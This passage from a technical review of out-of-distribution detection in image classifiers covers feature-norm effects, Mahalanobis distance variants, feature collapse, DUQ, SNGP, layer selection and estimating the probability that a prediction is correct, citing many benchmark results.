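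Suppose a class has the weights (+1, −1, +1). An image with features (3, 0, 2) has a class score of 5, which is also the sum of its features. An image with features (1, 2, 1) has a sum of 4 but a class score of 0. Training tends to align the active features of familiar images with the positive weights of their class, so for those images the length of the feature vector, measured here by the sum, behaves like classifier confidence. The conclusion that OOD images have shorter features then depends on assuming that they also get low class scores, which is the same assumption that makes softmax confidence unreliable.

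In Park and colleagues' tests on a small ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, feature length separated OOD images from the training images even when the training labels were random. It separated OOD images from new ID images only if images with the same label had something in common.

Müller and Hein found that the rule often fails on ImageNet networks. Features of natural OOD images, such as those in NINCO, were often longer than ID features, while those of noise images tended to be shorter. They attribute the earlier findings mostly to simple networks trained for a long time. This can't fully explain those findings, because Sun and colleagues saw shorter OOD features in an ImageNet ResNet-50. Whether OOD features are longer or shorter than ID features seems to depend on the network and the OOD set.

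The choice of layer also matters. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses feature length as the score, but notes that unfamiliar images can also activate a network strongly. It creates artificial OOD images from ID ones and picks the layer where their feature lengths differ most. *T2FNorm* (2023) normalises features during training but advises against doing so when scoring, because in a network trained this way normalisation makes OOD features resemble ID ones. This is consistent with the advice to normalise before computing a Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary network, where feature length can vary for reasons unrelated to whether an input is OOD, because T2FNorm's training makes length informative.

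### When length reflects how common a class is

Feature length can also vary because the training set is uneven. In *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, Peng, Chen and Gu (2026) studied versions of CIFAR in which some classes have far fewer images than others. In the networks they plotted, features of rare classes were 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as those of common classes. A detector that treats greater length as evidence of unfamiliarity will tend to reject valid inputs from rare classes.

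They compared four versions of Mahalanobis distance on the same CIFAR-10 network, with the AUROCs below.

| Features | One covariance per class | Shared covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.465 | 0.454 |
| Normalised | 0.777 | 0.857 |

Normalisation produced most of the improvement. Sharing the covariance helped only after normalisation, when it gave the rare classes a matrix estimated from much more data than their own. The shared matrix also had a small constant added to its diagonal, so this detector is nearly the same as Mahalanobis++. On CIFAR-100, the combination raised AUROC from 0.504 to 0.784.

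The improvement is large partly because the starting point was worse than guessing. A score computed from the class scores of the same CIFAR-10 network already reached 0.851. Peng and colleagues also applied the combination to ten other CIFAR-10 networks, most of them trained with specialised methods for uneven data. It did better than raw Mahalanobis distance on eight of them and slightly worse on two.

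### Subtracting the distance to the training data as a whole

Normalisation changes the features, but it is also possible to correct the score. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtracts a second distance:

RMD_c(z) = MD_c(z) − MD₀(z)

MD_c is the usual squared distance to the mean of class c. MD₀ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of all the training data, with a covariance computed without class labels. The score of an input is the negative of its smallest RMD over the classes. Apart from a constant and a factor of 2, this is the log of the ratio of the best-fitting class's density to the density of one broad Gaussian, which serves as the assumed distribution of OOD inputs, p_out.

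Ren and colleagues illustrated the benefit with simulated data in 1,024 dimensions. Two ID classes have means of −1 and 1 in the first dimension, and OOD inputs have means of −3 and 3. The other 1,023 dimensions contain noise with the same distribution for all inputs, and the standard deviation is 0.25 in every dimension. An OOD input lies about 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. As with any fixed shift in high dimension, noise from the other dimensions obscures much of this increase, and AUROC was only 0.83. The class Gaussians and the broad Gaussian are almost identical in the noise dimensions, so subtraction cancels the contributions of those dimensions, and it raised AUROC to 1.

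The same cancellation can hide an OOD input. Suppose OOD inputs match an ID class in the first dimension but are shifted by 8 standard deviations in another. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance again increases by about 64 and gives an AUROC of about 0.83. The shift adds the same amount to both terms of relative distance, so its AUROC drops to 0.5. Subtracting a global fit therefore helps when OOD inputs differ along the directions that separate the classes, and hurts when they differ along directions in which all classes look alike.

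Real networks show some of this pattern. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, images from CIFAR-10 deviated more than ID images along the 120 directions of greatest variance, but hardly more along the rest. Relative distance raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. Ren and colleagues also tested pretrained models before and after fine-tuning (further training) on the ID data.

| ID data and model | Before fine-tuning: ordinary | Before: relative | After fine-tuning: ordinary | After: relative |
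|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 0.672 | 0.799 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| Users' requests, BERT | 0.755 | 0.920 | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Bacterial DNA, BERT-style model | 0.485 | 0.604 | 0.559 | 0.720 |

They suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the features that don't distinguish classes, leaving less for the subtraction to cancel. The DNA model is an exception, since relative distance still helped it a great deal after fine-tuning.

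Across Müller and Hein's 44 ImageNet networks, subtraction on raw features lowered average FPR95 on near OOD sets from 62.5% to 58.8%, but their averages imply that it raised FPR95 on far sets from about 29% to 30.5%. On normalised features, it made almost no difference on the near sets (52.9% against 53.3%) and raised FPR95 on the far sets from about 23% to 29%. Normalisation therefore appears to make subtraction unnecessary for a typical ImageNet classifier.

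### Keeping part of the length

Normalisation removes all variation in length, but a milder correction is possible. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, rescale each feature vector as

φ_β(z) = z / |z|^β

which changes its length from |z| to |z|^(1−β) and keeps its direction. Setting β to 0 gives the raw features, and setting it to 1 gives normalised ones. The table applies several values to the cat and the aeroplane from the first example.

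| β | Distance from the new cat to its neighbour | Distance from the aeroplane to its neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 69.7 | 13.2 |
| 0 | 3.49 | 2.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.35 |

At β = 0.5 the cat is already closer than the aeroplane. A β above 1 reverses the order of lengths, so the longest vectors become the shortest. This separates the two inputs further, but only because the aeroplane's vector was originally short. For OOD inputs with long vectors, it could have the opposite effect.

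Janiak and colleagues apply this scaling before computing Mahalanobis distances. The best β varied widely with both the network and the OOD set, and was sometimes negative. Tuning β on OOD images would make the detector depend on those images, so they looked for a guide to choosing it that used only the ID features.

Their guide is the product of two quantities. One is m, the average local intrinsic dimension, which they estimate from the 50 nearest neighbours. The other is the within-class spectral slope, which describes how quickly the variance inside classes falls from one direction to the next. They sort the variances along the principal directions from largest to smallest, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and fit a straight line to their logarithms:

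ln λᵢ ≈ a + s·i

If the variance halves every 100 directions, then |s| = 0.0069, and with m = 20, m|s| = 0.14. Across networks with raw features, a lower m|s| was associated with better detection for both ordinary and relative Mahalanobis distance.

To choose β for a given network, Janiak and colleagues compute m|s| for values of β from −2 to 2, average the products at the two ends of the range, and pick the value in between whose product differs most from that average. For most networks this is where m|s| is highest, although across networks a high product was associated with worse detection. They acknowledge that this pattern need not hold within one network, and offer a partial explanation based on how much the scores of ID inputs vary. A fitted formula containing the intrinsic dimension, the slope and a measure of how far the spectrum departs from a straight line had a median rank correlation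 of only 0.54 with that variation. The rule is best judged by its results, since the theory does not establish which turning point to choose.

The table gives FPR95 averaged over the same five OOD sets, for the 12 networks in the main comparison and for all 21 in the full results.

| Score | 12 networks | 21 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 51.6% |
| k-NN distance | 40.1% | 42.3% |
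| Mahalanobis, raw (β = 0) | 37.2% | 40.4% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised (β = 1) | 36.0% | 37.6% |
| Mahalanobis, chosen β | 35.3% | 37.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, raw | 37.2% | 38.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 36.1% | 37.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, chosen β | 35.8% | 37.3% |

Choosing β improved on plain normalisation by 0.7 points on the smaller set of networks and 0.4 on the larger one. Among the 21 networks, it lowered the FPR95 of ordinary Mahalanobis distance on 13, made no difference on 2 and raised it on 6. It helped most where full normalisation raised the error. On an augreg ViT, normalising raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the chosen β kept it at 35.8%. On EVA02-L, a large network, the chosen β gave 40.2%, worse than both the raw features (37.0%) and the normalised ones (37.8%).

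## What the learned features keep and discard

Normalising a feature vector or choosing another kernel can only reweight information that the vector already contains. If a network gives an aeroplane the same feature vector as a cat, no distance computed from those vectors can separate the two. Researchers call this feature collapse. Training for classification encourages it by rewarding a network only for telling the known classes apart.

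### Why classification training discards differences

*Beyond the Class Subspace* illustrates the problem with a linear network. Each input is x = y·a + s, where y is the label (+1 or −1), a is the direction that separates the two classes, and s is variation that has nothing to do with the label. For simplicity, let s be perpendicular to a. The network computes features z = Ax and a class score w·z, and training minimises

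E[log(1 + e^(−y w·Ax))] + (λ/2)(|w|² + |A|²)

The first term is the classification loss and the second is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. If A responds to s, the class score becomes noisier and the penalty grows, so the best A ignores every direction except a. So moving an input by any vector δ perpendicular to a leaves its features unchanged, since A(x + δ) = Ax, however large δ is.

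Several parts of training lead deep, nonlinear networks to discard information about their inputs. Random crops and colour changes, applied to training images to improve accuracy, teach a network to ignore position and colour. Late in training, the feature vectors of each class often shrink towards the class mean, which is called neural collapse. The means of C classes differ along at most C − 1 directions, so in a fully collapsed ten-class network with 512 features, the feature vectors of the training data don't vary along at least 503 directions.

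A Mahalanobis detector can still work despite this, because it gives heavy weight to even small deviations in directions where familiar inputs hardly vary. But it loses this advantage if OOD inputs don't deviate there either. *Beyond the Class Subspace* tested this on six datasets whose features had collapsed severely. In 28 of 30 experiments, OOD inputs had larger components outside the class directions, on average, than familiar inputs did, so training usually weakens the signal but doesn't remove it.

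### A network trained on cats and tested on dogs

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as OOD inputs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The same architecture can separate cats from dogs when both are training classes, so it doesn't lack capacity, but telling cats from trucks doesn't require the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

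Class scores fail for the same reason, since a network computes them from the features. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs was nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks.

Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" to measure how much information the features of larger networks keep. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD features using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. They tested it on held-out features from two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. The OOD sets were iNaturalist, Textures and ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from ImageNet's parent collection, ImageNet-21K, that belong to none of the thousand training classes. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not separate ID from OOD cleanly. Li and colleagues call the gap between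 the oracle's AUROC and 1 an irreducible error, which no method based on those features can avoid.

The oracle is linear, so calling its errors "irreducible" is too strong. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 for both ID and OOD inputs, but its standard deviation is 1 for ID inputs and 3 for OOD inputs. A linear classifier can only rank inputs from low to high or from high to low, so its AUROC is 0.5. Ranking them by distance from the mean gives 0.80. The oracle's errors are good evidence that ID and OOD features are hard to separate, but they don't set a limit for methods with curved decision boundaries, such as Mahalanobis distance.

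### The useful directions change with the OOD set

Even when the features contain the difference between ID and OOD inputs, a detector has to find it among hundreds of directions. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis on ID and OOD features together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result. This raised Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle, so most of their avoidable error came from irrelevant directions.

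On one vision transformer, the 32 directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist significantly worse, so the directions can't be chosen in advance without knowing which OOD inputs will arrive. Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to cancel irrelevant directions using only ID data, but on the transformers it did negligibly better than the ordinary distance or did worse.

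Selecting directions from ID data alone can still help. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, kept only the principal directions of the training features and discarded the others. On convolutional networks, this improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, but not enough to put it in the group of best scores. Removing directions in which the training data hardly vary can reduce noise, but the training data contain no information about which of the remaining directions a future OOD input will deviate along.

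A closer fit to the training features does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues gradually moved the covariance matrix used in Mahalanobis distance towards the identity matrix, which turns the score into Euclidean distance. On a ResNet-50, the fit to familiar images steadily worsened while detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

### Larger networks and other remedies

Training on more varied data should lead a network to keep more varied features. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, the largest of which was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabeled web images. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of softmax confidence was 77.4% for a ResNet-50 and 56.2% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2. The oracle still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, and the best of six real detectors did worse than the oracle on every network.

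Some of the benefit of pretraining comes from overlap with the test images. In a survey of 54 networks, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while their accuracy hardly changed. ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had probably trained on them or on others of the same classes. The jump therefore doesn't show that the networks would detect classes missing from their pretraining data.

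Li and colleagues also tested remedies that leave the size of the network alone:

- Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give equal probabilities to all classes on a separate set of outlier images. It improved detection on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions by more than 10%.
- An extra "other" class worked only for outliers like those used in training. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", caught bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
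- Averaging over plausible settings of the last layer helped less as the training set grew, because epistemic uncertainty then shrinks for OOD inputs too.

### How much of the critique survives

One good defense of feature distances is that pretrained and contrastive features often do much better than those of an ordinary classifier, as Sun and colleagues' contrastive networks did on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining over many classes generally helps.

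The other reply is that users rarely need to detect every shift. A hospital may want its classifier to work on images from a new scanner and to flag only images of the wrong organ. Li and colleagues agree here too, and describe OOD as something the user defines. Their example is training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a density model of breeds would assign every dog a far lower density than any cat. A user who wants to detect animals other than cats and dogs needs features that ignore breed.

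Training on class labels doesn't push a network to keep differences that the labels don't require, so a detector that uses only the network's features isn't guaranteed to catch every new class. The dog experiment demonstrates this clearly. But the claim that feature distance measures the wrong thing altogether goes too far, because a proxy can work well when the features suit the shifts that matter. New classes that resemble the training data remain hard to detect, even with strong networks. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set, no combination of network and detector had an FPR95 below 64.4%. A Mahalanobis-type score was the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every network.

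### DUQ and its class centroids

Since the trouble starts in training, several groups changed the network so that distant inputs would keep distant features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed one such method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). DUQ replaces the softmax layer with one centroid e_c for each class. A matrix W_c turns the features f(x) into n numbers, and an RBF kernel compares these with the centroid:

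K_c(x) = exp(−|W_c f(x) − e_c|² / (2nσ²))

The network predicts the class with the largest K_c, and its uncertainty grows with the distance to that class's centroid. Unlike softmax probabilities, which must add up to 1, the K_c can all be close to 0, so the output can indicate that an input fits none of the classes. *probly* (2026), which implements many uncertainty methods, sets σ to 0.1. With this setting, K_c is 0.61 if the n numbers typically differ from the centroid by 0.1 each, and 0.011 if they differ by 0.3.

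Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and pulls each image's vector towards the centroid of its class, which is a moving average of the class's vectors. With this training alone, an aeroplane could still be mapped to the cat centroid, so DUQ adds a penalty that pushes the length of the gradient of the summed K_c with respect to the input towards 1. A gradient near 0 would mean that changes to the image hardly affect the output.

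The penalty provides only a weak guarantee. Small input changes perpendicular to the gradient leave the summed K_c almost unchanged, and a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 pixel values, has 3,071 independent directions perpendicular to the gradient. The penalty also applies only at the training points, whereas OOD inputs lie elsewhere.

According to *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024), DUQ performs as well as deep ensembles but needs only one network. Deep ensembles train several networks separately and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The paper also builds a variant of DUQ that replaces the penalty with an architecture that limits stretching and shrinking by construction.

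### SNGP and the limits on stretching and shrinking

Liu, Lin and Padhy (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, started from a worst-case analysis. They argued that a network can give the best possible uncertainty estimates only if it can measure how far an input lies from the training data. Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), requires the hidden layers h to satisfy a two-sided bound for any inputs x and x′:

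L₁|x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L₂|x − x′|, with 0 < L₁ < L₂

The lower limit prevents feature collapse by keeping distinct inputs from sharing a feature vector. The upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

SNGP obtains the bound from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Such a block computes h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose that g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α, with α below 1. The difference h(x) − h(x′) is then x − x′ plus a vector at most α times as long, so

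(1 − α)|x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ (1 + α)|x − x′|

Without the added x, the block would have only an upper limit, and g could map every input to the same point. To keep α small, SNGP applies spectral normalisation, which rescales a weight matrix when it can stretch a vector by more than a chosen factor.

The bound loosens quickly with depth because the factors multiply, so a network can satisfy it and still map an aeroplane image extremely close to a cat image. With α = 0.5, ten blocks may shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58 times. With α = 0.9, they may shrink it to one ten-billionth or stretch it 613 times.

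No choice of α can give a positive lower bound that holds for all possible images, because a continuous map from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features must give some different inputs identical features. Such a bound could hold for the images that occur in practice if these vary in few enough directions. Even then, it would preserve pixel distances between images, which D'Angelo and Henning found to be an unreliable guide to familiarity.

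The other half of SNGP is its output layer, an approximate Gaussian process on the features. The variance of this process grows with distance from the training data. The longer *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) describes the aim as a practical way to make a network sensitive to distance, not a more accurate approximation of an exact Gaussian process. Liu and colleagues reported in 2020 that, on image and language tasks, SNGP was competitive with deep ensembles in accuracy, calibration and OOD detection, and better than other single-network methods.

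### Does the distance bound do the work?

If preserving distance explained these results, enforcing it more strongly should improve detection. Postels and colleagues tested this in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) and found that, across methods that try to preserve distance, regularisation strength did not correlate strongly with either OOD detection or calibration.

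In tests where conditions gradually changed, SNGP was the only single-network method that was consistently better calibrated than the entropy of softmax probabilities. Methods that score hidden features directly were poorly calibrated. SNGP was also the only one that took its uncertainty from its predictive distribution, which suggests that its advantage more likely came from the output layer. As a group, single-network methods were considerably worse calibrated in these tests than Bayesian methods that scale to large networks.

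Later work has kept the design. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), as *probly* describes it, combines spectral normalisation and residual connections with a Gaussian for each class, much like a Mahalanobis detector. Valdenegro-Toro still credits DUQ and DDU with high-quality estimates of epistemic uncertainty from a single network. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) repeats the warning that such estimates depend on the architecture and training choices, citing Postels and colleagues. These methods may well detect OOD inputs, but the evidence doesn't show that the distance bound is the reason.

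### Training on a single kind of image

The training data also determine which differences are useful for a network to keep. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet each contain very different kinds of picture, so colour and texture help to tell their classes apart. In a set of tissue slides, every class comes from the same kind of microscope, so the features that distinguish a slide from a street scene are the same for all classes and don't help to classify the slides.

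*Beyond the Class Subspace* tested this on eight datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images, food and rocks. It measures collapse by the effective rank, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is the share of the variance along principal direction i. Ten directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 10. In six of the datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes. For rocks, which vary widely in appearance even within a class, it was about 62 times the number of classes.

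The table gives the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance, averaged over the eight datasets. FPR95 here follows Zhang and colleagues' convention, so it measures how often familiar images are wrongly flagged.

| Network | OOD: other kinds of image | OOD: held-out classes of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 32.0% | 80.8% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on the dataset | 22.3% | 68.3% |
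| DINOv2, not fine-tuned | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50, guided by DINOv2 | 13.9% | 59.1% |

Without fine-tuning, DINOv2 features separate other kinds of image almost perfectly, but they are the worst in the table at detecting held-out classes. Fine-tuning partly reverses this pattern. It makes the features reflect the differences that matter between classes, but as training continues, the effective rank falls and detection of other kinds of image gets worse. Contrastive training, which helped a lot on CIFAR-10, made Mahalanobis distance worse at detecting both types of OOD input. This training still uses the class labels, so it adds no pressure to keep features that all classes share.

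The guided network in the last row is also trained to predict, from its own features, the part of DINOv2's feature vector that remains after removing the directions that separate the classes. This helps preserve information that the labels don't require, and both error rates fell by about 11 percentage points. DINOv2 is needed only during training. Held-out classes remain a serious problem, since the detector still has to flag 59% of familiar images to catch 95% of the images from these classes.

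### Tighter classes and other training recipes

Researchers can also encourage collapse with CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each feature vector towards its class mean. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without this penalty, then scored images with a detector that combines Mahalanobis distance with two other signals. Removing CenterLoss raised average AUROC from 0.937 to 0.948 and lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 93.1%.

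Ray concludes that tight classes harm detection, but the experiment is too small to show it. The comparison used one random seed per version. Across five seeds, the AUROC of the version with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.0085. If the other version varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012, as large as the reported gain. The detector also learned to combine its signals using 5,000 images of house numbers, so it was not built from ID data alone.

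By contrast, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite experiments by Harun and colleagues, who controlled the degree of collapse during training and found that more collapse helped OOD detection. Both results are possible. Tight classes leave more empty space around each class, which makes detection easier if OOD inputs fall in that space but doesn't help if training pulls them into the classes as well.

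In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, and tested them on eight OOD sets. In an analysis of variance, the distance of the OOD images from the training data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of recipe and detector accounted for another 21%, more than either did alone. Without the near OOD sets, where every detector struggled, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

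Higher accuracy did not reliably improve detection. Up to 76.2% accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, the two were almost unrelated (−0.08). Some recipes that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, compress the features and make ID and OOD images overlap more. Detectors that rely on particular activation patterns or on class scores degraded most, while those based on distances or feature statistics were more stable.

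The study also separated familiar images that a network labelled correctly from those it mislabelled. The table shows AUROC for three detectors. The GRAM detector compares correlations between features, at several layers, with those in the training data.

| Detector | Correctly labelled ID against OOD | Wrongly labelled ID against OOD | Correctly against wrongly labelled ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
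| k-NN distance | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

Softmax confidence detects OOD images partly because it is high on the familiar images that the network labels correctly, so it often fails to distinguish a hard familiar image from an unfamiliar one. GRAM's scores contain no information about which images the network mislabels. Nearest-neighbour distance contains some, but less than softmax confidence.

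### Matching the detector to the network

Krumpl and colleagues used a single architecture, while Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on convolutional networks trained from scratch and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two others of similar scale. They sorted OOD sets into near, middle and far groups by distances between CLIP features.

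For the convolutional networks, OOD scores computed from the logits did best on near OOD sets. On more distant sets, the best scores measured distance to class means, class boundaries or neighbouring training points. For the transformer, the best scores mostly measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. This difference may arise because the convolutional features had nearly collapsed and the transformer's had not. The ranking also depends on dataset size. Normalised Mahalanobis distance was rarely among the best scores on these small datasets, but across a set of ImageNet networks it came first more often than any other score.

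They then asked whether a user could choose a detector from measurements of collapse. A simple statistical model used eight such measurements on the training data to predict a shortlist of about 8 of the 22 scores. They fitted the model on one family of convolutional networks, VGG-13, and tested it on another, ResNet-18. In the table, regret is how much worse the best score on the shortlist did than the best of all 22, so lower is better.

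| Choice | Near OOD | Middle | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Best single score for all networks | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |

The paper's main result is a reduction of 55% to 80% compared with the best single score. Much of that comes from allowing eight attempts instead of one, since a random shortlist also did better than a single score. Compared with the random shortlist, the reduction is 36% to 65%. A user without OOD data would still have to pick one score from the list. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones, so the method works only between closely related convolutional networks.

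### Which layer to measure

Most detectors use the last layer before the class scores, where training has had the most opportunity to discard irrelevant detail. Earlier layers keep more information about texture and colour. In Ray's experiments, adding features from a middle layer raised average AUROC from 0.927 to 0.937, though this gain is again within the variation between seeds.

The best layer depends on the OOD set. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, examined a detector from Lee and colleagues that computes a Mahalanobis distance at several layers and learns each layer's weight from example OOD images. The detector weighted early layers most heavily for some tissue slides, middle layers for video from inside the body, and late layers for ImageNet. Even two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, SSB-hard and NINCO, produced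 different weights.

Their own detector, PRISM, avoids these weights by joining the layers before measuring distance. It averages each layer's features over the image, normalises the result and concatenates the vectors from all layers. Principal component analysis of the training data then finds the 512 main directions. PRISM multiplies the squared Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part outside them, and a large product marks an input as OOD. It estimates everything from ID data. The table gives average AUROC on three groups of datasets.

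| Detector | Everyday images | Medical | Industrial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.815 | 0.578 | 0.731 | 0.708 |
| k-NN distance | 0.860 | 0.755 | 0.925 | 0.847 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised, last layer | 0.872 | 0.841 | 0.961 | 0.891 |
| Mahalanobis, layers weighted using OOD images | 0.748 | 0.984 | 0.938 | 0.890 |
| PRISM | 0.904 | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.939 |

The weighted detector ranked first on medical images, where it could be tuned on OOD examples, but its AUROC on ImageNet was only 0.544. PRISM's largest advantage over the normalised last-layer distance was also on medical images. OOD images there often come from different equipment or procedures, and early layers are likely to preserve such differences. On the medical sets, the part outside the main directions did slightly better alone (0.957) than the full product. On ImageNet, PRISM reached 0.900 and the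 last-layer distance 0.899, so the earlier layers added almost nothing.

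## From distance to a probability that the prediction is right

Someone deciding whether to act on a prediction needs to know how likely it is to be right. Distance alone doesn't give that probability, because a model can label far inputs correctly and near ones wrongly. Converting distance into a probability requires labelled examples that the model did not train on, and usually the model's confidence.

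### Rulers on skin photographs

In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained networks to diagnose skin lesions from photographs without rulers, and breast tumours from ultrasound scans without written annotations. They used images with rulers or annotations as OOD inputs. This change is a covariate shift, so a network could still diagnose the lesion or tumour correctly. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18, averaged over five training runs.

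| Images | Score | Familiar against OOD | Right against wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Softmax confidence | 0.493 | 0.640 |
| Skin | Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 | 0.621 |
| Ultrasound | Softmax confidence | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Ultrasound | Mahalanobis distance | 0.771 | 0.527 |

Mahalanobis distance was much better at detecting rulers and annotations, but worse at predicting errors. On ultrasound scans, it predicted errors barely better than chance. The distances came from an early layer, which suits detecting simple visual marks, but Anthony and Kamnitsas report the same weakness at predicting errors in every layer they tried.

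They also removed the ruler or annotation from each of the 478 OOD images and compared the diagnoses with and without it. Some marks had raised the network's confidence, and some diagnoses were right only when the mark was present. Filtering by softmax confidence increased the share of such diagnoses among the accepted OOD images. These diagnoses count as successes when error prediction is measured, although they could fail at a hospital that places its rulers differently. Filtering by distance first and then by confidence rejected more predictions, but the remaining ones were more accurate and depended less on the marks.

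### Four conversions on ten held-out cases

Suppose the cat-and-dog model labels ten held-out photographs. The table gives each one's distance to the nearest training photograph, and how many of its five nearest training photographs have the label the model predicted.

| Case | Distance | Neighbours that agree | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 5 | right |
| 2 | 0.15 | 5 | right |
| 3 | 0.20 | 3 | wrong |
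| 4 | 0.25 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0.30 | 4 | right |
| 6 | 0.40 | 3 | right |
| 7 | 0.50 | 2 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.60 | 4 | right |
| 9 | 0.80 | 4 | wrong |
| 10 | 1.00 | 5 | right |

A new photograph arrives at a distance of 0.55, and three of its five neighbours agree with the prediction.

An input's distance can be converted to a quantile, the share of held-out cases that lie farther from the training data. Three of the ten held-out photographs lie farther away than the new one, so its quantile is 0.3. Quantiles put distances from different networks on one scale, from 1 for the closest inputs to 0 for those beyond every held-out case. But 0.3 isn't the chance that the prediction is right. The model labelled two of the three more distant photographs correctly.

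**Error rate against distance.** The model labelled four of the five closest held-out cases correctly and three of the five farthest. The new photograph falls in the farther group, so its estimated probability of being labelled correctly is 60%. Isotonic regression replaces the two groups with the steps that best fit the data without letting accuracy rise with distance. It gives 100% up to 0.15, 75% from 0.20 to 0.40 and 50% from 0.50 onwards, so the new photograph gets 50%. Neither estimate is precise, because the standard error of a rate from five cases is about 22 percentage points. A photograph at a distance of 5 would also get 50%, because the held-out data end at 1.00 and the last step continues beyond them.

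The neighbours can vote on the prediction. Three of the five agree with it, which gives a raw estimate of 60%. In the held-out cases, the model was right in six of the seven where at least four neighbours agreed, but in only one of the other three, so a better estimate is 33%. A vote also ignores distance. If all five neighbours of an aeroplane were cats, the vote would be unanimous even if they were all far away.

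Splitting ten cases by distance, votes and softmax confidence would leave most groups empty, so researchers fit a formula or a small network that combines all three. Ramalho and Miranda trained a small network to predict an ImageNet classifier's mistakes from an image's ten nearest neighbours, whether their labels matched the prediction, and softmax confidence. The table compares the network's AUROC with those of its inputs and of Mahalanobis distance.

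| Score | Right against wrong predictions | Familiar against unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average neighbour distance | 0.772 | 0.816 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.786 | 0.835 |
| Share of neighbours that agree | 0.818 | 0.822 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.844 | 0.818 |
| Trained blend | 0.862 | 0.846 |

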